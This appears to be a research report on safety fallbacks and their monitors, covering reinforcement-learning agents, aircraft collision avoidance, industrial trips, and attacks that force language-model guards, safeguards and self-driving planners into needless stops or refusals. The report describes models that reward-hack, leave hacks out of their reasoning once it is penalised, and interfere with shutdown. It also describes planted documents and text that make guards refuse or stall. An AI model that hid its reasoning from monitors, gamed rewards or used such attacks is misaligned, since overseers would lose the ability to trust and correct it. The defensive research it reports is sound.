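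Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from their current policy, need a log of the actions they proposed. If the log contains the fallback's action instead, the agent never learns that its own proposal was bad. SAC can learn from other controllers' actions, and on the pendulum it did equally well with either log.

Phan and colleagues found a similar effect on another version of the pendulum task, with two other algorithms. When the fallback overrode an agent during training, some agents learned from the fallback's action. The others learned from their own rejected proposal, with a large penalty, and the training run ended. After a million training steps, the researchers tested every agent from the same 1,000 starting positions. In every test run, the agents that had learned from the fallback's actions produced an action that would set off the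 trigger, while the penalised agents never did.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the log, because the two groups also differed in the penalty and in how their training runs ended. But it does suggest a difficulty for safe interruptibility. Recording the executed action is one way to make Q-learning ignore interruptions, but PPO and one of the algorithms in the second experiment adjust the policy directly, which is the case that Orseau and Armstrong left open. In these experiments, agents that adjusted the policy directly and learned from executed actions mostly failed at the task or depended completely on the fallback.

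Phan and colleagues build on this result in Neural Simplex, where they retrain the neural controller while the baseline controller drives. The neural controller keeps proposing actions that the system does not carry out, and a simulation computes where each would have led one step later. They found that retraining worked better when they added random noise to these proposals and also collected examples while the neural controller was driving. Both changes gave the controller a wider range of situations to learn from.

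The pendulum test measures whether an agent still sets off the trigger, so it tests for avoidance, but only a harmless kind. The trigger fired when an action would take the pendulum out of the recoverable set, so an agent could avoid setting it off only by not taking such actions.

### When the fallback stays on

Many developers intend to keep the filter in use and care mainly about how well the agent and filter work together. Oh and colleagues tested this combination on Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard tasks for safe reinforcement learning, to check their theorem that a perfect filter does not reduce the agent's performance in the long run. In one task, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall.

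The experiments used two filters, both with a learned fallback. One relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. With the simulating filter, the car never broke a safety rule during training in five runs of each task. With the neural network filter, it committed some violations, but two kinds of agent trained without a filter committed more.

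The filtered agents ended with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the circle task, the simulating filter also made training faster and led to a higher final reward than the neural estimate did. Training was probably faster because driving fast near a wall causes many crashes, and the filter kept the agent from exploring them. The goal task left less room for improvement, because the car could often reach the goal without going near an obstacle.

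These results concern performance and safety with the filter on. Oh and colleagues also kept the filter on after training, as their theorem requires. A car that steered toward the wall on every lap and relied on the filter to turn it away could therefore score as well as one that steered properly.

In the quadrotor experiments, training with the filter also made control smoother. An agent trained without the filter may keep pushing against a limit when it later flies with one, while the filter keeps pushing it back, which is a form of chatter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how abruptly the rotor commands changed. The figure was 16.4 for agents trained without the filter, 7.5 for agents trained with it and a penalty weight of 1, and 3.0 when the weight was 100.

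Filtered training also needed less experience. Ordinary training took 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as the full method, which also started every training run from a safe state. But each step of the full method took about five times as long to compute, so needing fewer steps matters mainly when experience is hard to collect, as on a real drone. The share of training steps that broke a limit fell from 83% to 0.2%.

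Agents trained without the filter but penalized for breaking a limit flew almost as smoothly as those trained with it, with a figure of 3.2 at the largest penalty. On a real quadrotor, where the highest possible return was 375, ordinary training reached 264, compared with 316 for the best filtered training and 312 for training with only a penalty. The filter's clearest advantage was therefore safety during training, but this advantage was smaller in the simulator for the real drone. There, the filtered agents with the best return still broke a limit on 6% of training steps, compared with 14% for the agents with only a penalty.

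### A penalty on a language model's reasoning

The closest comparable evidence for language models comes from a mistake in a training run at Google. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut, such as making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. Google penalized such shortcuts during the run, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's reasoning as well.

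Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this as a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

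The 61% refers to words, so it overstates how many hacks went unmentioned. Suppose the model committed 100 hacks in a batch of tasks at the start, and hacks increased by 26%, as their signs in the solutions did. It would then commit 126 hacks in a similar batch at the end. The number it mentioned would fall from 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46.

This resembles the delivery robot that could reduce its penalty by being detected less often. In Google's run, the probability of detecting the behaviour from the reasoning fell from about 89% to 64%, while the behaviour apparently got worse. If a service had used the same reasoning monitor to trigger a fallback, it would have triggered less often per hack and missed about four times as many hacks.

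The comparison has limits. No fallback took over during this run, so the run provides no evidence about dependence. A language model can also leave a word out of its reasoning and still submit the same solution, whereas a car can't change its distance from a wall without moving. Learned avoidance may therefore be easier when the monitor reads text the agent writes than when it measures a physical state.

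It is also uncertain whether the penalty caused all these changes. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty suppressed the words. This comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, because a model may discover more shortcuts during any long training run. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the incident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

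OpenAI had deliberately produced a similar result. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, its researchers used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking in another model's work on programming tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read that model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), it caught 95% of cases of one trick with the reasoning and 60% without it. When the researchers penalised the reasoning of a different model, that model cheated less often but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned the cheating.

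The penalty reduced cheating in OpenAI's experiment but probably not in Google's. In both, it made the remaining cheating harder to detect, so a developer who saw only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the penalty helped.

A model can also leave things out of its reasoning without such a penalty, as the 11.2% at the start of Google's run suggests. Naru News reports that Anthropic put hints about the answers into questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. When the model changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A trigger that relies on written reasoning therefore misses some cases even before training makes it less reliable.

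In some tests, language models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. None of these results replaces the experiment with the docking agents, which researchers trained with a working fallback and then tested without it. A similar experiment on language models would compare a model's behavior with and without the monitor that used to stop it.

### Whether fewer triggers mean more safety

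The docking experiment comes closest to testing this, because Hamilton and colleagues counted how often the fallback intervened and how often the agents broke the limits without it. The table compares PPO agents trained with a fallback but no penalty to those trained with both. It leaves out one fallback that did not work in three dimensions.

| Task and fallback | Steps with an intervention, fallback on | Steps over a limit, fallback off |
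|---|---|---|
| 2D, Simplex, precomputed | 242 → 1 | 155 → 1 |
| 2D, Simplex, simulated | 137 → 108 | 148 → 148 |
| 2D, filter, precomputed | 288 → 199 | 127 → 153 |
| 2D, filter, simulated | 290 → 205 | 115 → 156 |
| 3D, Simplex, precomputed | 149 → 0 | 134 → 1 |
| 3D, Simplex, simulated | 153 → 0 | 152 → 1 |
| 3D, filter, precomputed | 296 → 65 | 133 → 6 |

The penalty removed nearly all the violations when it also removed most of the interventions. When it removed only a fifth to a third of the interventions, the number of violations stayed the same or rose, so a modest drop in interventions did not mean the agent was safer in this experiment.

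In the three set-ups where violations per trip did not fall, the penalised agents flying alone were still over the limit on a smaller share of their steps, about 40% compared with roughly 90% for the agents without a penalty. Their totals were no lower because they flew for more than twice as long. They also docked more often.

Success rates can also hide violations. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained with the Simplex fallback, a precomputed safe set and no penalty docked in 85% of attempts with the fallback and 83% without it, so by this measure they didn't depend on it. But without the fallback, they broke the speed limit on an average of 155 steps per attempt.

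The number of triggers also depends on the monitor. In two dimensions, agents trained without a fallback but with a penalty for speeding broke a limit on only about one step per attempt. The filter with a precomputed safe set still intervened on 135 steps when it was switched on, because it makes small corrections well before the limit. The filter that simulated ahead, which is missing from the table, was much worse. In three dimensions, it intervened at every step, and similar agents docked in 80% of attempts without it but only 3% with it. Those agents were among the safest in the study, yet they set off hundreds of triggers per attempt.

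To tell whether an agent has become safer, researchers need a measure of harm that the agent was not trained against. In simulation, they can switch off the fallback and count collisions, or test the agent with a second monitor that works differently. Google detected the silent hacks because it also checked the solutions for signs of hacking.

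## Experiments in which an attacker forces the fallback

An attacker can disrupt a machine by triggering its safe fallback when nothing is wrong, so that a car stops, a robot waits or a language model refuses to answer. This can happen even when every part of the safety mechanism works as its designers intended. Security researchers call an attack that makes a system unavailable a denial of service. In a semantic denial of service, the attacker gives the system an input that leads it to an over-cautious decision, rather than crashing the software or flooding it with traffic.

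Cautious design makes the fallback easier to force. In the earlier example, a crash did 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, so the car had to brake once the probability of danger exceeded about 0.1%. An attacker can therefore force a stop by making an empty road look just over 0.1% likely to be dangerous, whereas causing a crash would require making a real hazard look at least 99.9% likely to be absent.

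The attacker also needs some control over the monitor's input. They may place objects in the scene, feed false signals to a sensor, publish a document that a language model will read, or change the template an app wraps around each user's request. Anyone can leave a box beside a road or publish a web page, but changing a template usually means breaking into someone's software or tricking them into installing an altered version.

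### Planners that stop for objects beside the road

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, searched the behavioural planners in self-driving software for over-cautious decisions. These planners decide whether the car should cruise, stop or change lanes. Their caution comes from ordinary program rules rather than a separate monitor, but a needless stop has the same effect either way.

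To find needless stops, the researchers first had to define them. Stopping for a box in the middle of the lane doesn't count, because the car should stop for it. They therefore wrote planning invariants, which are rules for what the planner should do in a given situation if the surrounding objects meet certain conditions. For example, if a car is following its lane and every stationary object is completely outside that lane, the car should keep driving.

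Their tool, PlanFuzz, then looked for exceptions:

1. It took a moment from a simulated drive and added boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or other vehicles.
2. It moved any object that broke the conditions to a nearby position that met them.
3. It ran the planner and measured how close the program came to a decision to stop, for instance how much free width was left before it would have treated the lane as blocked.
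4. It kept the arrangements that came closest, varied them and tried again.

The researchers tested the planners in versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and in Autoware, another open-source system. They found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven could stop a car permanently, one could keep it from ever making a necessary lane change, and one could cause an emergency stop. Eight came from over-cautious rules and one was probably a programming error.

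One flaw in Apollo came from the planner's fixed safety margin of 0.4 m between the car and any stationary object. With the car's width set at 2.11 m, the planner needed 2.91 m between objects on either side. A narrow city lane is only 2.7 m wide, so objects just outside an empty lane could make the planner treat it as blocked. Autoware kept 1.2 m free on each side, so a car two metres wide needed 4.4 m, although even a motorway lane is usually no wider than 3.6 m.

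In simulation, a car running Autoware stopped about 10 m before two boxes beside the road and was still there half an hour later. A car running Apollo waited at an empty junction because the planner counted bicycles parked off the road as traffic that had arrived first. Another gave up a lane change because a car was following closely behind it, although the target lane was empty.

The researchers also recorded sensor data from a real car in a car park, where a box and a rubbish bin stood beside a marked lane. Autoware's planner produced a stop decision in every recorded frame. A person was driving, so the test doesn't show what a self-driving car would have done next.

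Developers can use the same search before they release a planner. Starting from scenes that had already led to a flaw, PlanFuzz found it again in 46 seconds on average, while a general-purpose testing tool found none of the nine flaws in repeated 24-hour runs. Fixing the flaws is harder, because a smaller margin would prevent some needless stops, but the car might then hit an object that moves or that its sensors have located inaccurately. Wan, Shen and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks as the car slows down, so the car could creep through a gap too narrow for it at full speed, but they left the design of such a margin to later work.

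Later studies extended the search to other kinds of scene and software. *Natural Adversaries* (2024) tests autonomous vehicles with realistic arrangements of roadside objects. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) looks for natural-looking scene changes that mislead software for mapping the road as the car drives. Images that misled one such model also affected VAD, a planner that the attack had not used. Images that made the mapping model detect false road boundaries shifted VAD's planned path by about 0.45 m on average. VAD combines several camera frames, which seems to have given it some protection. The experiment did not measure forced stops.

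Robots that take spoken instructions can be attacked more directly. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) reports that safety warnings of a few words at most could halt robots controlled by four different language models. The success rate reached 98.3% in longer conversations. Filtering out suspicious wording doesn't help much, because the warnings were ordinary ones that a robot should obey if they are true. With defences in place, the robots made fewer hard stops but kept acknowledging warnings, raising false alerts or waiting, so counting only hard stops would overstate how well the defences worked.

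### False objects in lidar data

Many self-driving cars detect obstacles with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested how two simple controllers respond when this detection goes wrong. The automatic emergency brake acted when the estimated time to a collision fell below 1.2 seconds. The cruise control kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead.

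In one experiment, researchers first ran six driving scenarios 120 times each in a simulator, without errors. The emergency brake fired in 6.1% of these runs, always for a real hazard. The researchers then altered the list of detected objects before it reached the controllers.

| Error in the list of objects | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A false object appears | Emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs |
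| The car ahead disappears for over 0.4 seconds | Collision in 27.3% of motorway runs |
| Detections flicker between frames | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |
| Objects seem closer than they are | Emergency braking 46.2% more frequent |
| Objects seem 20% farther away | Braking on the motorway 0.5 seconds late on average |

Most of the false objects that caused emergency braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds. They caused no collisions, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds, which makes a rear-end collision more likely.

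The controllers' simple rules made these failures easy to trace, but also caused some of them. The emergency brake had no memory, so when a hidden car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked late. It also committed to a full emergency stop after a single brief detection.

Ganiuly and colleagues then added three more rules. Requiring an object to appear in three frames in a row cut needless emergency braking by 63.7%. Limiting how quickly the braking force could change removed most of the repeated braking. Slowing down when detections became unstable cut motorway collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% and made journeys 6.8% longer on average. With all three rules, needless emergency braking fell by 54.1%, less than with the three-frame rule alone. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two figures may cover different sets of runs.

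The experiment did not include an attacker who adapts to these rules, for instance by making detections flicker so that the car slows down. Slowing down is at least a milder fallback than an emergency stop.

The exact percentages also call for caution because some of the paper's figures appear inconsistent. It reports that peak braking in normal runs was no more than 6.0 m/s², but elsewhere that it exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of normal cases. The shortest time to collision in the normal runs was 1.6 seconds, so a brake set to fire at 1.2 seconds should not have fired in any of them, unless one figure uses true distances and the other uses estimates.

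### Harmless requests that a safeguard blocks

Many language-model services check requests with a separate safeguard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which classifies each as safe or unsafe. Chat models also learn to refuse unsafe requests themselves. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tried to make these safeguards block harmless requests, whereas most attacks on them are meant to get harmful requests through.

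The researchers considered four kinds of attacker. Two insert a short piece of text into the user's prompt template. One of these knows the safeguard's internal parameters, while the other can only send it queries. The remaining two corrupt the examples that a developer uses to train the model further, one to make it refuse requests in general and the other to make it refuse requests containing a particular phrase. The researchers tested each attack on general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension.

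| Target | What the attacker can do | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Insert text, knowing the parameters | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Insert text, using only queries | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Insert text, using only queries | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Insert text, using only queries | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Corrupt the training examples and insert a phrase | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | Corrupt the training examples and insert a phrase | 12.5% |

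The inserted text was only about 10 to 40 characters long and often looked like nonsense. As with other induced triggers, the safeguard's ordinary false-positive rate does not limit how often an attacker can trigger it this way.

Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger. When the researchers barred a list of toxic words from the attack text and inserted it at a random place in the request, the first version blocked 39% of requests and the third blocked 82%. GPT-4o resisted the attack much better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to step-by-step reasoning, but that is doubtful because GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. Its greater general ability may be enough to explain the difference.

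They also tried two existing defences, one that makes random changes to each request and one that adds a protective prompt. Both reduced the attack's success, but the safeguard then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. These defences may well do more damage than the attack, because a weakened safeguard affects everyone, while the attack affects only users with an altered template.

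*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports a similar weakness in guard models that check images as well as text. In tests that simulated realistic users, its attack made the models flag safe content in 78–84% of cases.

### Documents that make a model refuse

An attacker doesn't need access to the template if the model reads documents that anyone can write. Many services search a collection of documents for each question and pass the best matches to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) planted documents in such a collection. The documents drew the model's attention to an obviously harmful request, so it refused to answer the user's harmless question.

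This method is much less effective on newer models. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated it on a standard set of questions. It blocked 75% of them on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, but only 6% on GPT-5.2. Newer models are better at ignoring instructions that come from a document instead of the user.

The researchers' own attack, TabooRAG, plants documents that describe the subject of a question as restricted for legal or safety reasons. The documents contain no instructions, but they lead the model not to answer. The researchers developed each document on one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and then tested it unchanged on nine models. With one planted document per question, GPT-5.2 failed to answer 76%, 69% and 95% of the questions in three sets, counting only those it could answer without the attack. These figures include answers such as "I don't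 know", so some of the failures may not be safety refusals.

The attack probably transfers because developers train their models to refuse similar things. Switching to another company's model may therefore give little protection.

Li and colleagues tested six defences on GPT-5.2, and none worked well on all three sets. Rewording the user's question cut the attack's success from 69% to 44% on one set but hardly changed it on the others. A fake-news classifier cut it from 76% to 54% and from 95% to 77% on two sets but had almost no effect on the third. Some filters made the attack slightly more successful, probably because they removed useful documents and left the planted one. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) instead adjusts the model's internal activity to reduce needless refusals.

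### Guards that take too long

The gate that checks an agent's actions is often itself a language model, called a guard. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that an attacker can delay the agent without changing the guard's verdict. They planted text that resembled the guard's own safety checklist. Guards built on eight different models wrote 13 to 63 times as much as usual as they worked through it, and the agent could do nothing until they finished.

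Most operators would set a time limit on the guard's checks, but then they have to decide what happens when it runs out. The researchers tested both choices with an agent that carried out ten tasks in an online shop, where planted text slowed the guard. When the system blocked every action whose check timed out, it blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks instead of five. When the system allowed those actions, the agent completed six tasks but also submitted a payment that the guard had not checked. Ten tasks are too few to show a reliable difference in completion, but the one payment shows that allowing timed-out actions can let a payment through unchecked.

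A designer could limit the damage by choosing the fallback rule according to the action. If a check times out, the agent might still be allowed to search for a product, while a payment would wait for a person's approval. The attacker could then delay payments but not force one through, and most of the agent's harmless work would continue.

When several agents share a guard, one planted document can delay them all. In one test, a single check took more than 12 minutes, and agents that had not read the document waited about two minutes each. Separate time budgets per agent would help. In another test, planted text in a code project led a guard to rate harmless actions as medium or high risk. Without the text, the guard had never rated these actions as high risk.

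Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable guards are more vulnerable because they follow the planted checklist more faithfully. Their results on this are mixed. The same text slowed a guard based on GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 28, but it slowed one based on DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoner, by a factor of only 7.

### What each side pays

The attacker usually pays once, while the defender pays every time the trigger fires.

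| Attack | Cost to the attacker | Cost to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Objects beside the road | A few ordinary objects and the search for a flaw | A stopped car and the traffic behind it, until someone intervenes |
| Planted document | About nine model calls per question | A refusal whenever the search finds the document for that question |
| Planted text in a code project | $0.07 to $0.46 per version | Up to an hour of checking per task |
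| Altered template | Access to the user's software and a search for suitable text | Most of that user's requests |

Zhou and colleagues estimate that the checks for one coding task would normally take 138 seconds and that the planted text raises this to over 59 minutes. They seem to have assumed that time increases in proportion to the amount of text. They say they tested 20 coding tasks, but their summary of the results includes only three for each place they hid the text.

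The difference is smaller in money alone. The guard normally wrote about 84 tokens, or word fragments, per action, and the most effective text multiplied this by 26. Over 15 actions, that adds about 31,000 tokens. If a million tokens cost $1, the defender loses about three cents per task, which matters much less than the lost hour. The file keeps working until someone removes it, so one that cost seven cents to make costs the defender more than the attacker from the third task on, and one that cost 46 cents does so from the fifteenth.

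Defences also have drawbacks when nobody is attacking. The defences for Llama Guard, for example, made it much less accurate on ordinary requests. But defenders have advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before an attacker does, and they can see which document or object came before a fallback. Removing that document or object may take only minutes.

### Simulation, access and detection

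Few of these attacks took place under real conditions. The cars were simulated, apart from the recorded drive in the car park, and the lidar study inserted its errors after the detection stage. Its figure of 41.8% therefore applies only if an attacker has already created a convincing false object. The planners are also several years old, and newer ones that learn from data may fail differently. The evidence is stronger for language models, because the researchers ran the same kinds of models that services use, but they tested them on their own copies of websites, document collections and code projects.

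The attacks also differ in the access they require. Someone who can alter a user's template could instead make the app crash. Zhang and colleagues reply that a crash is easier to notice than a series of refusals that look like normal caution. They are right, but their point applies only to attackers who already have that access. The document attacks are more worrying because the only access the attacker needs is the ability to publish a document. The attacker still has to predict the user's question and get the document into the search results. TabooRAG got its documents into the results for 71% to 100% of questions with its standard search system.

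Some attacks are easy to detect. A person who inspects a template may notice a meaningless string, and a filter can flag text that is unusually hard to predict. The newer attacks are harder to detect because they use fluent prose. A common detector of planted instructions gave the text that slowed the guards a score below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection helps only if the service then does something better than the fallback the attacker wanted. If a service refuses to answer whenever it finds a suspicious document, the attacker still succeeds. The service would do better to discard the document and answer from the others.

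Developers can also train models to resist induced triggers. *DACE* (2026) has one model rewrite harmless requests to look dangerous, then trains another model not to refuse them. A model trained only on such requests might also start to answer dangerous ones, so developers have to test it with disguised harmful requests.

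## Operating experience in aircraft and industrial plants

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and test copies, but fighter aircraft and industrial plants have used automatic fallbacks for years in service, where lives depend on them. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

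### How Auto GCAS works

Auto GCAS resembles a Simplex system with a human pilot as the advanced controller. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe five steps:

1. The system locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path.
3. It builds a profile of the terrain the aircraft could reach.
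4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it carries out a last-second recovery and returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

The trigger fires when the aircraft would come within a safety buffer of the terrain even if the recovery began immediately. The F-16 always recovers by rolling until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5g. Engineers could verify this one manoeuvre in advance, and pilots know it from their training.

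The Auto GCAS designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, although it is the system's purpose. The system therefore must not act during aerial refuelling or landing, at speeds too low for its recovery manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers accepted missed triggers in these situations because the fallback itself could cause a crash.

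### Why it waits until the last moment

Earlier systems only warned the pilot, so they couldn't help one who was unconscious. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that false warnings were so common that pilots quickly learned to ignore them or switched the systems off. A later Pentagon study, which Niedober and colleagues cite, found that pilots were still flying working aircraft into the ground as often as before, despite numerous warning systems.

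An automatic recovery solves that problem but makes false triggers more disruptive, because the aircraft may suddenly pull up during a mission. Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and one told researchers that pilots would probably do so after a single false recovery.

Suppose a cautious version prevents 99.9% of these crashes when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off on a fifth of their flights. If those flights are as dangerous as the others, it prevents only about 80% of crashes. A version that waits longer, but that pilots always leave on, prevents 98%. The earlier rule, which favoured braking at a 0.1% risk of a crash, leaves out part of the harm from a false trigger, which is the protection people lose if they then disable the fallback.

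The developers had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles to find out how late the trigger had to be. Each pilot started a recovery at the limit of what felt comfortable and then rated their anxiety, which helped to identify recoveries started earlier or later than intended. The tests led to the rule that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground. Earlier researchers had tried to define a nuisance by height. Niedober and colleagues explain that a time limit works for different aircraft because the last possible moment already depends on how well each one can manoeuvre.

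The developers treated 1.5 seconds as the limit on the total safety buffer for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path. In the student's dive, at over 900 feet per second, that corresponded to more than 1,350 feet. A larger buffer would have made the system fire too early for pilots to accept it, so the limit on false triggers determined how accurate the map and sensors had to be.

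Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Other reasons were its reliability, the familiar manoeuvre, and two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches. The interviews are good evidence of what these pilots wanted, but the researchers did not give a second group an earlier trigger to see how many would switch the system off.

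### Saves and needless recoveries

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. According to Air Combat Command, the system carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure, and more than 600 F-16s had it by 2016.

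With no failures in 1,670 recoveries, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18%, at the 95% confidence level. This record also shows only that the recovery works once it starts. The 98% figure covers a wider range of failures, including crashes in which the system would start too late or not at all.

The Air Force has publicised the saves but does not seem to have published the number of false triggers in service. The data probably exist, because the system is required to record every activation. Without them, the best public evidence that false triggers are rare on the F-16 is that pilots accept the system.

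More detailed figures exist for a version that NASA developed for small aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested it in over 60,000 simulated situations, and it prevented a collision in 98.45% of those that called for it. They also ran it on position data from real flights by Cessna 172s, a common light aircraft, to see when it would have taken over. It would have done so at least once in 34% of 8,241 flight segments, and 6,757 times in 3,377 hours overall, or about twice an hour.

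Most of these activations happened near runways. A student practising landings descends toward the ground every few minutes, and the system can't easily distinguish this from an impending crash. The system already had zones around runways where it would not act. In one month's data, these zones reduced the share of flight segments with an activation from 60% to 34%, but many aircraft triggered it just outside them.

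The system should have had fewer false triggers than the F-16's because it has three escape manoeuvres (climbing to the left, straight ahead or to the right) and triggers only when the last of them is about to become impossible. A larger choice of fallbacks allows a later trigger, but this didn't prevent enough false triggers when the pilot intended to land.

These figures are estimates, because no pilot flew with the system on. The researchers reconstructed each aircraft's bank angle and other details from its recorded positions, and in rare cases the recorded altitude was wrong. Some of the activations were justified, for instance when a pilot practised emergency landings away from a runway. Even so, a system that prevents about 98% of collisions in simulation can be unusable in daily flying.

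### Needless shutdowns in industrial plants

Industrial plants have a similar fallback, the safety instrumented system. It consists of sensors, controllers and valves that stop a process when conditions become dangerous. Engineers call such a stop a trip, and they call a trip without real danger a spurious trip.

*Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) describes a gas-fired boiler with three sensors that measure its water level. If at least two of them report that the level is extremely low, a safety system closes the gas valves, because the boiler may explode if they stay open. The system also counts a faulty sensor as reporting extremely low water, so two faulty sensors stop the boiler even when it has plenty of water. If the sensors merely disagree, the system only alerts the operator.

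After a spurious trip, the plant loses production while engineers look for the cause and restart the process. The restart also exposes workers to danger they would otherwise have avoided. Unburnt gas may have collected in a boiler, so operators have to clear it before they relight the burner. Temperatures and pressures change quickly during a restart, and people do by hand much of what normally runs automatically. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while operators were starting up a unit after maintenance.

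IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, defines graded levels of how reliably a system must act when there is danger. It also requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips, but leaves the figure to them.

### Two votes out of three

Designers can reduce both errors by using several channels, each with its own sensor, and letting them vote. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of wrongly voting to trip in a year, and a 1% chance of failing to vote for a trip when there is danger. The channels fail independently, and a faulty one stays faulty until an annual inspection.

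| Rule | Chance of a false trip | Chance of a missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two can trip | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If either of two channels can trip the plant, a trip is missed only when both fail, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01. But a false vote from either one is enough to stop the plant. Requiring both to agree reverses the figures. With three channels, an error requires at least two wrong votes, which has a probability of

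3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

*A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026) gives the probability that a two-out-of-three voting system works as 3R² − 2R³, where R is the probability that each channel works. For R = 0.99 this is 0.9997, but for R = 0.5 it is still 0.5, so voting doesn't help if each channel works half the time or less.

Two-of-three voting isn't always the best choice. If real danger arises once in ten years, letting either of two channels trip the plant is better when an accident does more than about 990 times as much harm as a spurious trip. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), which proposes similar voting for AI systems, points out that the majority may overrule the only channel that can detect a particular problem.

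### When the channels fail together

The table assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that 10% of each channel's errors have a cause that affects every channel at once, such as a wrong calibration. Each channel then has a 0.1% chance of a shared error and a 0.9% chance of one of its own. The chance of a missed trip with two-of-three voting rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%, mostly because of the shared cause. With two channels, either of which can trip the plant, it rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. The two-channel rule therefore loses almost all of its advantage over two-of-three voting in preventing missed trips, while its rate of false trips is still about 1.9%.

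The boiler may have a shared cause of this kind. Water density changes with pressure, so the system uses pressure readings to correct the level readings. It has three level sensors but only two pressure sensors, so a wrong pressure reading could distort more than one vote.

Designers can reduce shared errors by making the channels different. The survey of redundancy systems describes the Boeing 777's flight computers, which have three similar channels, each with three dissimilar computing lanes. A design flaw in one type of lane should therefore leave the other two types working. Such differences also make an attack harder, but someone who can reprogram every channel controls whether the channels trip, so the 1% figures no longer apply.

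### Intruders in the safety system

In 2017, intruders broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. Security researchers call the software they used Triton. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, report that the intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. (The authors say that nobody has confidently identified the company, but E&E News names it as Petro Rabigh.)

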